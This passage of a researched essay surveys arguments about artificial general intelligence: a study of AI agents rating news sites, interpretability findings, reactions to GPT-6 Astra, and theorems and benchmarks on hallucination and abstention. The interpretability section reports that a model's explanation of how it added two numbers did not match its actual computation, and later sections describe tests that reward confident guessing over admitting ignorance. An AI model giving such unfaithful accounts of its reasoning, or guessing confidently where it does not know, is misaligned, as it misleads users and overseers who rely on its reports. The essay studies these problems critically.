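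People and the agents both usually put factual accuracy first. The agents then gave high priority to whether a site discloses its owners and funding, which people often ranked last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The agents rejected 77 percent of the sites that people had judged reliable.

Loru and colleagues think the models create an illusion of knowledge, which they call "epistemia", when a plausible-looking judgement takes the place of checking the evidence. A reader who sees a model's fluent verdict on a site may assume that the model investigated it, when it may only have associated certain words with unreliability.

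The danger is real, but the experiment does not show that people avoid it. The participants' verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The agents caught every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. Loru and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers look into who is behind a site, as the agents' criteria require, and that people tend to mistake fluent writing for truth. The term "epistemia" seems to fit the human participants at least as well as the models.

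The experiment also did not observe anyone's reasoning. People and agents both ranked accuracy first, but Loru and colleagues attributed this to deliberation in people and to word associations in the agents. Their evidence about the models is indirect and comes partly from keywords that the models gave to explain their verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and write that people often withheld judgement when the evidence was unclear, while models remained confident. The main text of the study reports yes-or-no verdicts and no measure of confidence. The direct comparison also covers few sites and only one model, which newer models have since overtaken.

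### Mechanism and performance

The phrase "statistical approximation" covers two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The claim about mechanism is that the way language models produce answers rules out intelligence, however good the answers are. The claim about performance is that models will prove unreliable in use, especially in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can test the claim about performance by giving models work to do, but no behaviour could refute the claim about mechanism.

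At Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses an old thought experiment to argue that whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it produces its replies. In the thought experiment, a machine looks up its replies in a table that contains a suitable one for every possible typed conversation. The machine would converse perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that good output alone never establishes intelligence. When people judge one another to be intelligent, they also consider that other people have brains like their own.

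This is right as a point of logic, but it has little bearing on actual language models because no such table could exist. A keyboard with 50 symbols can produce about 10^1,699 different messages of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A network with a trillion parameters can't store a separate reply to each message. If it answers most of them sensibly, it must be using regularities that many messages share. Maudlin replies that size is beside the point, and that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which his thought experiment does not show.

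Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that comparing people with language models is unfair because only the models' intelligent behaviour has a known alternative explanation. He says engineers know that the models work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", so establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

No machine could meet that standard if its workings always account for its behaviour, whether or not anyone has traced them. People may not meet it either, yet they would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human thought in terms of brain cells.

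In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) insists on distinguishing what intelligence is from how anyone could detect it. The distinction is sound, but it matters less if AGI means a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, because that definition is only about what the system can do. Even Salvaggio grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He thinks comforting a lonely person is different, because a machine can produce comforting words without providing company.

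A theory about mechanism can still be useful if it predicts failures. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter writes on his site that judges' opinions give legal reasons even when politics or views about economic policy influenced the decision. A model trained on the opinions would not learn those other reasons, so he predicts that it would decide cases like a law student rather than a judge. Another commenter answers that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. Either way, it would limit how well a model could predict court decisions, and researchers could measure that limit. The limit may not be permanent, because legal scholars have written at length about judges' unstated reasons, and models can train on that work too.

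### What trained networks compute

Vannacci's phrase describes how a model gets its parameters, not what the model then does with an input. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, which could be a list of word frequencies, a rule of thumb or an exact procedure, and knowing the training objective doesn't tell you which of these the model learned. Developers now also reward models for correct answers, so even the training objective is no longer just to produce plausible text.

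Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned by looking for patterns of internal activity that seem to represent something, altering them, and checking whether the output changes as expected. One contributor at Leiter Reports cites such work against the common claim that models only interpolate, or fill in the gaps between their training examples. The contributor adds that the claim is hard even to state, because when inputs have very many dimensions, nearly every new input lies outside the range of the examples.

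In one of the cited studies, from 2025, the philosopher Raphaël Millière and two colleagues followed a small transformer through its training. They gave it short programs with lines such as "a = 7", "b = a" and "c = b", and asked for the value of one variable. At first the network guessed. It then learned a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program. Finally it learned to trace the chain from each variable to the next, which the researchers confirmed by altering its internal activity. The training objective stayed the same throughout, so nobody could have worked out from it alone which method the network was using.

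Larger models show a mixture of methods. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity for Texas, then for Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had combined two facts, which it would not have needed to do if it had only memorised the answer.

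When the same model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Its explanation did not match its computation, which is a reason for caution about the keywords in Loru and colleagues' study.

Another experiment from 2025 supports the critics. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. It had apparently learned shortcuts for predicting orbits rather than the law that produces them.

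"Statistical" is thus a fair description of the training, but what a network learns varies from task to task. In an extreme case, small arithmetic networks that Papazov and colleagues trained in 2026 learned procedures that the researchers could write out as rules and prove correct. Much less is known about large models. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

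### The argument after GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 revived the dispute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He was particularly struck by how it played ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to discover. Astra wrote itself compact notes on each game's state and what the controls did. Marcus has urged developers for nearly a decade to build systems that use explicit symbolic models of this kind, and he felt vindicated. But he said that nobody knew how robust the ability was, or much about how Astra worked, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

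These games are relevant to two of the failures that Quattrociocchi and colleagues had listed, poor transfer to new situations and a lack of persistent goals. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. Its score rose from 63 percent to almost 100 percent when the surrounding program preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Some apparent lapses of persistence may therefore come from that program rather than the network. The games provide less evidence about another complaint, that people still have to define, evaluate and correct much of a model's work, because a game has a fixed goal and shows players when they have reached it. Marcus and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, both say that success on it does not prove AGI.

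Chen has continued to argue that the problem of creating AGI is solved. A lecture announcement from UC San Diego Extended Studies attributes experts' resistance to conceptual, emotional and commercial causes. This explanation omits disagreement about facts, such as how often models break down in unfamiliar conditions.

By November, Marcus was arguing in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that even if reliability is improving, it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. A generally intelligent system could still lose money, so this argument doesn't settle whether AGI has arrived. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI a field of study, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. If the standard is human-level work, this comes close to conceding that Astra meets it.

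## Whether every AI system must sometimes be wrong

Critics of current AI often point out that language models hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. Chen and colleagues replied that people misremember things too. Some researchers go further than the critics and claim that mathematics guarantees such errors in every AI system, however well it is built and trained. Two unrelated fields seem to support this claim. Computability theory deals with what programs can do even with unlimited time and data, and statistics deals with what a model can learn from a limited sample of text.

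### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H always outputs yes or no to this question. Then we can write a short program, Contrary, that runs H to check whether Contrary itself halts and then does the opposite. Contrary loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no, so H is wrong about Contrary in both cases.

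The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so H could be a neural network or a large team of AI agents. It also covers any subject that can express questions about programs, including ordinary arithmetic, where a statement about whole numbers can encode whether a program halts. A program that must answer yes or no to every such question will therefore get some wrong. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) treats this as a standard consequence of results from the 1930s.

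### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) apply the same kind of reasoning to language models. They represent the truth by a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input text. They say a model hallucinates if its output differs from that of f for at least one text.

To prove that every model hallucinates, they choose the correct answers so as to defeat the models. They list all the models, including every stage of each model's training, and all possible input texts. The correct answer to the first text is then anything other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second text is anything other than the second model's, and so on. With three models and three texts, the result might look like this:

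| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | red | blue | red |
| Model 2 | blue | blue | red |
| Model 3 | red | red | blue |
| "Correct" answer | blue | red | red |

Every model gets at least one text wrong. If the correct answer to each text must also differ from the answers of all the models earlier in the list, every model gets infinitely many texts wrong.

The proof is valid, but it shows little about real facts. The correct answers in the table depend on what the models output, unlike the date of a battle. A model could get every real fact right and still fail against answers that somebody invented to contradict it. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so the result carries over. It does carry over to some questions, such as what a model will output next, but that doesn't show that models must be wrong about history or medicine. Van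 Rooij and colleagues made a similar leap when they drew a conclusion about human behaviour from a result about all possible distributions.

The definition is also much stricter than the ordinary meaning of hallucination. One wrong output among infinitely many is enough for a system to count as hallucinating, and because each text has only one correct output, "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination too.

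### Infinitely many errors can be rare

A model can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still rarely make a mistake. Suppose half of all queries are the same text, a quarter are a second text, an eighth are a third, and so on without end. A model that is right about the 20 most common texts and wrong about all the others makes a mistake about once in a million queries.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. For any set of correct answers and any distribution of queries, there is a learning method that makes the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given enough training data. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the learning method, not the kind of limit that Xu and colleagues proved.

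Suzuki and colleagues' learning method memorises every question and answer in the training data and returns a blank for anything else. It needs an impractical amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10^28 different texts of 20 characters. They acknowledge this and say they deliberately assumed nothing about language or truth. Real language has patterns, so a learner that uses them should need far less data.

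The theorem shows that infinitely many errors need not be frequent. It does not show that anyone can build a model that rarely errs. It assumes that the training answers are correct and that future queries come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the second assumption holds for human life.

### Declining to answer

A system can avoid mistakes by abstaining, or declining to answer. Imamura counts only a wrong yes or no as a hallucination, so a system that always abstains never hallucinates, but it is also useless. The more interesting problem is how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong.

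A standard example shows that allowing a system to abstain does not remove the limit. Some programs, when given their own text as input, print either 0 or 1 and stop. Suppose a system must correctly name the digit each of these programs prints, but may abstain about all other programs. For every program, it must eventually either answer or abstain. A critic writes a program that passes its input to the system, prints 1 if the system outputs 0, and prints 0 if the system outputs 1 or abstains. Given its own text, this program always prints a digit and stops, so the system must name that digit. Whichever digit the system names, the program prints the other one. If the system abstains, it avoids a false answer but fails to answer a question that has a definite answer.

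Imamura draws the same conclusion about mathematics. If a theory is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, and it has a definite set of rules and includes enough arithmetic, then no program that always finishes can output "yes" for every statement the theory proves and "no" for every statement it refutes. This limit does not apply to some simpler theories. For example, a program can settle every question in whole-number arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

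A program can still answer many questions within this limit. It can search for a proof or a disproof for a year and abstain if it finds neither. If the theory proves only true statements, the program is never wrong. A longer search lets it answer more questions, but no search is long enough to answer every question that the theory settles. Mathematicians also leave a conjecture open until somebody proves or refutes it, and people don't regard this as a lack of intelligence.

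Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of theorems about what AI cannot do. They conclude that the theorems based on limits of deduction rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. A system can still be extremely reliable without such a guarantee.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

Some thinkers have argued that these limits apply to machines but not to people. They rely on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and write a formula that means, in effect, "This system cannot prove this formula." If the system proved the formula, it would have proved a falsehood. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the formula, so the formula is true.

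The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. In a passage that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes to criticise it, Lucas says that the system cannot prove such formulas but that "we can see" that they are true. He reasoned that if a machine is a formal system, then for every machine there is a truth that a person can see and the machine cannot prove, so no machine is equivalent to a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

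The standard reply to Lucas is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that the formula is true if the system is consistent. Formal systems of this kind can normally prove that conditional statement themselves, but they cannot prove their own consistency. To go further than the system, a person has to know that it is consistent, which may be easy for a simple system. But Lucas needs a system that captures everything the person could ever prove, and people can't certify that their own reasoning as a whole is free of contradictions. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call this a core objection to the argument.

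History gives some reason for modesty here. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few principles that seemed obviously true. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that these principles led to a contradiction.

People also have their own sentences that they cannot consistently assert. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a version of this one in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so without contradicting themselves, but this is not evidence that Lucas is less intelligent than other people.

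In 1947, Turing drew a different lesson from the theorems. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) quotes him as saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is not expected to be infallible. Like people, such a machine can use methods it has not proved sound, and then correct the mistakes it finds.

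### Systems that people trust never to err

Panigrahy, of Google Research, and Sharan, of the University of Southern California, prove a more limited result than Lucas claimed. An earlier version of their paper described it as a limit on "safe, trusted" AGI, which sounds alarming until one reads the definitions. The current version uses three terms:

- **Accurate:** the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain. If it answers partly at random, it must have no chance at all of a wrong answer.
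- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate, for whatever reason.
- **Human-level:** the system has at least some chance of solving every single problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. The proof resembles Turing's. In the simplest case, the system always responds and always gives the same response to the same question. Somebody writes a program that asks the system whether the program itself halts. The program runs forever if the system says it halts, and halts otherwise. An accurate system can't say that the program halts, because the program would then run forever, so the program halts. People who trust the system can follow this reasoning and give the right answer, while the system has to abstain.

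Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. A system can always find out whether a program halts within, say, a trillion steps by running it for that long. But for one such program, an accurate system needs almost a trillion steps to answer, while people who trust the system's accuracy need only a proof of a few lines. Developers could train a new system to recognise this program, but somebody could then write another that causes the same problem for the new system.

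Allowing the system to state probabilities does not help either. Even if these may be off by up to 25 percentage points, the system must abstain on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99 percent.

The human advantage in all these cases comes from assuming that the system is accurate. People prove only that the program halts if the system is accurate, and the assumption lets them conclude that it halts. The system could output the same conditional, but it can't output the conclusion, because the program's behavior depends on the system's answers and not on people's.

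The same argument applies to people. Suppose a lamp lights up if Ann says "It will stay dark" and stays dark otherwise. Ann can't truthfully predict that the lamp will stay dark, but a bystander who expects her to avoid mistakes can. By the paper's definition, Ann would fall short of human level if she never made a mistake and other people trusted her not to, even though she may understand the lamp as well as the bystander does.

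Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior, and they say a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. An AGI that occasionally makes mistakes, as people do, is not accurate in their sense, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem matters more to someone who wants a system guaranteed never to err, because such a system would have to leave some questions unanswered, including a few that its users could answer.

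### Facts that appear only once in training

The computability theorems rely on contrived questions that hardly anyone would ask. Statistical theorems deal with more familiar hallucinations, such as wrong birthdays and invented events.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from any rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They show that even if the training data contains no false statements, there can still be a reason for a model to produce them.

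Their argument uses a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Turing's. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the facts in a training set appear only once, about 20 percent of the facts in further text from the same source will be new to the model.

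The other ingredient is calibration, which means that a system's confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to text generation. If a model is calibrated, all the statements it produces with a given probability together make up the same share of real text as of the model's output.

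The training data contains only 80 percent of the facts in real text, so about 20 percent of a calibrated model's statements must be claims that are not in that data. Nearly all of these claims are false, because the model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones.

The precise bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, provided that unseen statements are on average about equally likely to be true:

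hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of documents in the training set, each containing one fact. With a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the term before it is 0.03 percentage points. When 20 percent of the facts appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 19.3 percent of its statements about such facts. If half of them appear only once, this minimum is close to 50 percent.

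In "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate," Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Developers can accept worse calibration to reduce hallucinations, and already do so when they train models further after pretraining. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

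The bound also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, or about facts that follow from rules, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523. Language models have often invented article titles and made arithmetic mistakes, but those failures must have other causes.

### Recognising a valid answer and producing one

The bound applies to a model that produces text without being asked a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it to answers, including "I don't know", and to other kinds of error. The paper's main idea is that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. A model that reliably produced only valid answers could also be used to test validity, because it would give valid answers a high probability and invalid ones a low probability.

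To make this precise, they set the model a classification task. Half of the items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training data, and the other half are random errors. The model counts as judging an item valid if it gives the item a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid texts, then

error rate in producing text ≥ 2 × error rate in classification − V/E − δ

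The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that passes the threshold and the share of real text that does.

A birthday missing from the training data shows how closely the two error rates can correspond. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is slightly below the threshold, so it classifies every date as invalid. This is correct for the wrong dates, which make up half of the task, and incorrect for the true date, which makes up the other half, so the classification error rate is one half. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364 when the model names a date. A random guess is wrong with probability 364/365, and both figures are about 99.7 percent.

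A model may fail to recognise valid answers because it lacks information or because it is badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. The question contained all the information needed, so V3's failure is not evidence that some errors are unavoidable.

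A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. It satisfies the formula only because δ is large, since the phrase makes up all of the model's output but little of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ down, because whenever δ is not zero, the model can reduce its loss by raising or lowering the probabilities of everything above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining and nothing more. In the later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that one-off details cause unavoidable errors during pretraining, while recurring patterns such as grammar do not.

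To prove that other systems can avoid hallucination, they describe one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, but that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no available answer.

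The calculator and database would fall far short of AGI. The example shows that a system can easily avoid false statements if it answers few questions, but not how rare false statements can be in a system that answers as many questions as a human expert.

### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach models to abstain more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60 percent confident gains 0.6 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses when unsure scores higher on average.

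If the penalty for an error is three points, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The table shows how the penalty changes the best policy.

| Cost of an error | Average score for guessing at 60 percent confidence | Guessing pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 percent |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50 percent |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75 percent |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90 percent |

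A test must deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error to make guessing worthwhile only when a model's confidence is above t. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state this penalty so that a model can decide when to answer. They propose changing the main tests that developers already compete on, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence by comparison. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

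Students respond to the same incentive by guessing on multiple-choice exams and bluffing in written ones, so some exam boards deduct marks for wrong answers. A similar penalty can make abstaining score better than guessing when a model's confidence is low, but this helps little if its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

### How often models hallucinate and abstain

Measured hallucination rates vary widely between models, which is further evidence that no theorem fixes them. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the site Live in the Future lists rates in spring 2026 of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates cover only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and measure how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

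GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate of 86 percent applies to the remaining 43 percent, so it was wrong on about 37 percent of all questions and abstained on about 6 percent. Without a penalty for errors, its score is 57 out of 100, which is a strong result on a hard test. If it lost three points for each error, it would score about −54, which is worse than the zero it would get by abstaining on every question.

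*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test that asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe. The researchers told the models to reply "NA" if they did not know a species, though they were free to answer otherwise. Because none of the species existed, every answer except "NA" was a hallucination. The models still assigned the species to a category in 33.6 percent of cases, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for GPT-5 nano to 92 percent for a small Llama model. Larger models were not always better, since GPT-5 nano did slightly better than the full GPT-5. A model that always abstained would have scored perfectly, so the test does not measure whether models that avoid false answers also give true ones.

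Models often have information that they fail to use. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. It measured how strongly each model favoured starting an answer over starting a phrase such as "I don't know". On average, the models favoured answering on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. Yet this preference was usually weaker on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Given one question of each kind, picking the one with the weaker preference would identify the unanswerable question about 81 percent of the time.

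Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small fraction of each network's components, typically about 5 percent. Components in the earlier layers pushed toward answering, while others in later layers pushed toward abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small additional program that read these components' activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. At least some hallucinations therefore come from poor use of information that the network already has, which developers may be able to correct.

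It is less clear whether such corrections work on new kinds of question. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to decide whether to show each answer from the open model Qwen3-14B, and compared it with a filter based on the model's own confidence. They tested both on new questions from the quiz collection used in training. The filter showed answers to 20.2 percent of the questions, and 23.0 percent of those answers were wrong. The selector showed answers to 30.9 percent, and 14.5 percent of those were wrong. Its better results on both measures show that the filter was not at any mathematical limit.

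On questions from another collection, the selector again did better than the filter. But under a scoring rule that penalised errors, the selector did worse than a system that always abstained. Terven and colleagues conclude that reliable abstention across different sets of questions remains unsolved. Distribution shift can make both a system's answers and its judgement of those answers unreliable.

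### Human limits and general intelligence

If human thinking is computable, the theorems about halting and abstention apply to people as well as machines. Penrose denies that it is, but nobody has shown that people can answer every question that a program can't. The statistical theorems apply to people under the same conditions as to models. Someone who had to guess a stranger's birthday would be wrong about 364 times in 365. People normally avoid such errors by admitting that they don't know, which a model can also be trained to do.

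Imamura cites a 2024 study by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. Developers who train models on users' preferences could therefore reward hallucination even if they fixed the tests.

The computability theorems rule out only systems that correctly answer every question in a very wide range. The statistical theorems rule out systems that faithfully reproduce the patterns of real text and never state a falsehood. AGI does not have to be either kind of system, because a person of normal intelligence makes mistakes and leaves many questions unanswered.

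One feature of the statistical framework conflicts with that goal. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, Kalai and Vempala's original framework has no separate notion of truth, and a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. If that source is Wikipedia, a model counts as hallucinating whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. So would a model that discovered and proved a new theorem. Scientists are supposed to produce statements that no existing document contains, and they need to be able to tell which of those statements are true.

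The objection at Daily Nous that professionals know their weak subjects is relevant to general intelligence, because a system that could not recognise its own weak subjects would need constant supervision, however much it knew. None of the theorems implies that machines can't learn to recognise them. But Terven and colleagues' selector failed on the second set of questions, which shows that learning to do this for one kind of question may not be enough for another.

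## How well any learner can predict

When a learner fails on a new kind of question, as Terven and colleagues' selector did, the method may be poor or the data may not contain enough information. Knowing how well the best possible learner could do with the same data helps distinguish these causes. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner that comes close to this ideal.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

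Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol of a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the symbols so far. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power −L, where L is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The method then compares the total weight of the programs that output each possible next symbol.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. A 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever fits it, and so does a 20-bit program that prints 01 five times and then only ones. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only candidates, the method would give odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next symbol is 0. If a 1 appeared, the shorter program would be ruled out and the longer one would have all the weight.

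Programs may also give probabilities instead of definite symbols. The method then takes a weighted average, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, writes as

M(x) = sum over all programs i of w(i) × μᵢ(x)

where μᵢ(x) is the probability that program i gives to the whole sequence x, and w(i) is the program's weight. The sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so M(x) is at least w(i) × μᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

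total loss of M − total loss of program i ≤ log₂(1/w(i))

The loss is the one developers use to train language models, measured here in bits. For a 1,000-bit program, the right-hand side is 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is. Over a million predictions, M's average loss therefore exceeds that program's by at most 0.001 bits per prediction.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound on M's errors. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence exactly, the probabilities M gives to wrong symbols add up to at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, even over an infinite sequence. M can therefore give the wrong bit a probability above one half at most 1,386 times. If the source is partly random, like the faulty lamp, M's probabilities approach the true ones, but the error caused by the randomness remains.

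These last two guarantees assume that some program describes the source. Sterkenburg points out that natural sources may not satisfy this assumption, but the comparison between M and other programs holds for any sequence. The length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, though that number may be large.

### Why no program can do the same

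The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no program can learn every computable pattern. Given any program that predicts bits, a computer can run it and generate a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the program gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the program never predicts it better than a coin toss would. Solomonoff's method would learn the sequence, so no program can carry out that method exactly.

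A program can still approximate Solomonoff prediction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that some algorithms get closer to the ideal probabilities at each step, for example by running more programs for longer. But nobody can tell in general how close they have come, because a short program that has printed nothing for a year may still produce the right sequence tomorrow.

### AIXI as an argument that AGI is possible

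Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the ideal predictor to an agent called AIXI, which acts as well as predicts. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, weights the programs by length as before, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

A Hacker News commenter replying to ICBTheory's *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* cites AIXI as suggestive evidence that AGI is possible. The commenter says Hutter proved that AIXI is a universal intelligence whose only shortcoming is that it needs infinite computing power.

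AIXI shows that one fixed rule, stated in a few lines of mathematics, can cope with a vast range of environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. The idea of general intelligence is therefore coherent. But AIXI is not a program, and its definition doesn't establish that any program performs nearly as well in a realistic time.

AIXI's claim to universality needs qualifying. A predictor sees the next symbol even when it guesses wrong, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In 2015, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that with an unlucky choice of programming language, AIXI may never explore, because it starts out assigning a high probability to losing all future reward if it departs from some routine.

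The fact that AIXI is uncomputable is also weak evidence against AGI. Mathematicians can define perfect play in chess by working back from every possible ending. No computer can carry out that calculation, but programs still beat the world champion. The Hacker News commenter's other argument, that human brains are physical systems that already have human-level intelligence, is better evidence that AGI is possible than AIXI is.

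### Powerful predictors are complex

In 2006, Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program can come close to the ideal by learning every reasonably simple sequence. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. For any predictor, a slightly longer program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence whose every symbol the predictor gets wrong. A predictor that eventually learns all sequences of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also constructed predictors that do this with only slightly more than n bits, so the limit is nearly exact.

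The theorem concerns learning all sequences up to some complexity. A very simple predictor can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros.

Current methods don't depend on the kind of short master algorithm that Legg's result counts against. The code that trains a language model is short compared with the trained network, which can hold trillions of bits, and most of the network's complexity comes from its data. Legg also proved that, because of Gödel's theorem, mathematicians cannot prove how powerful a particular predictor is once its complexity passes a moderate level. Developers may therefore build very capable predictors without ever having a proof of what those predictors can learn.

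### Why learning needs assumptions

Guerzhoy used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that a learner needs the right inductive bias. A lamp with two switches illustrates the theorem. The switches have four combinations of positions, and the lamp can be lit or dark for each, so there are 16 possible rules. Suppose a learner has seen the correct result for three of the combinations. Two of the 16 rules fit those results, and they disagree about the fourth combination. If all 16 rules were equally likely, any prediction about the fourth would be right half the time, however the learner made it.

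The same holds for larger problems. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner does as well as guessing on inputs it has not seen.

The usual reply is that our world is not a uniform draw from all possible worlds. If it were, a million past sunrises would be no evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow, and almost nothing would have a short description. Fewer than one in 10^29 of all 1,000-bit strings can be described in 900 bits or fewer, whereas an ordinary compression program shrinks a long English text to less than half its size. Solomonoff's method can succeed despite the theorem because its weights build in the assumption that short descriptions are more likely.

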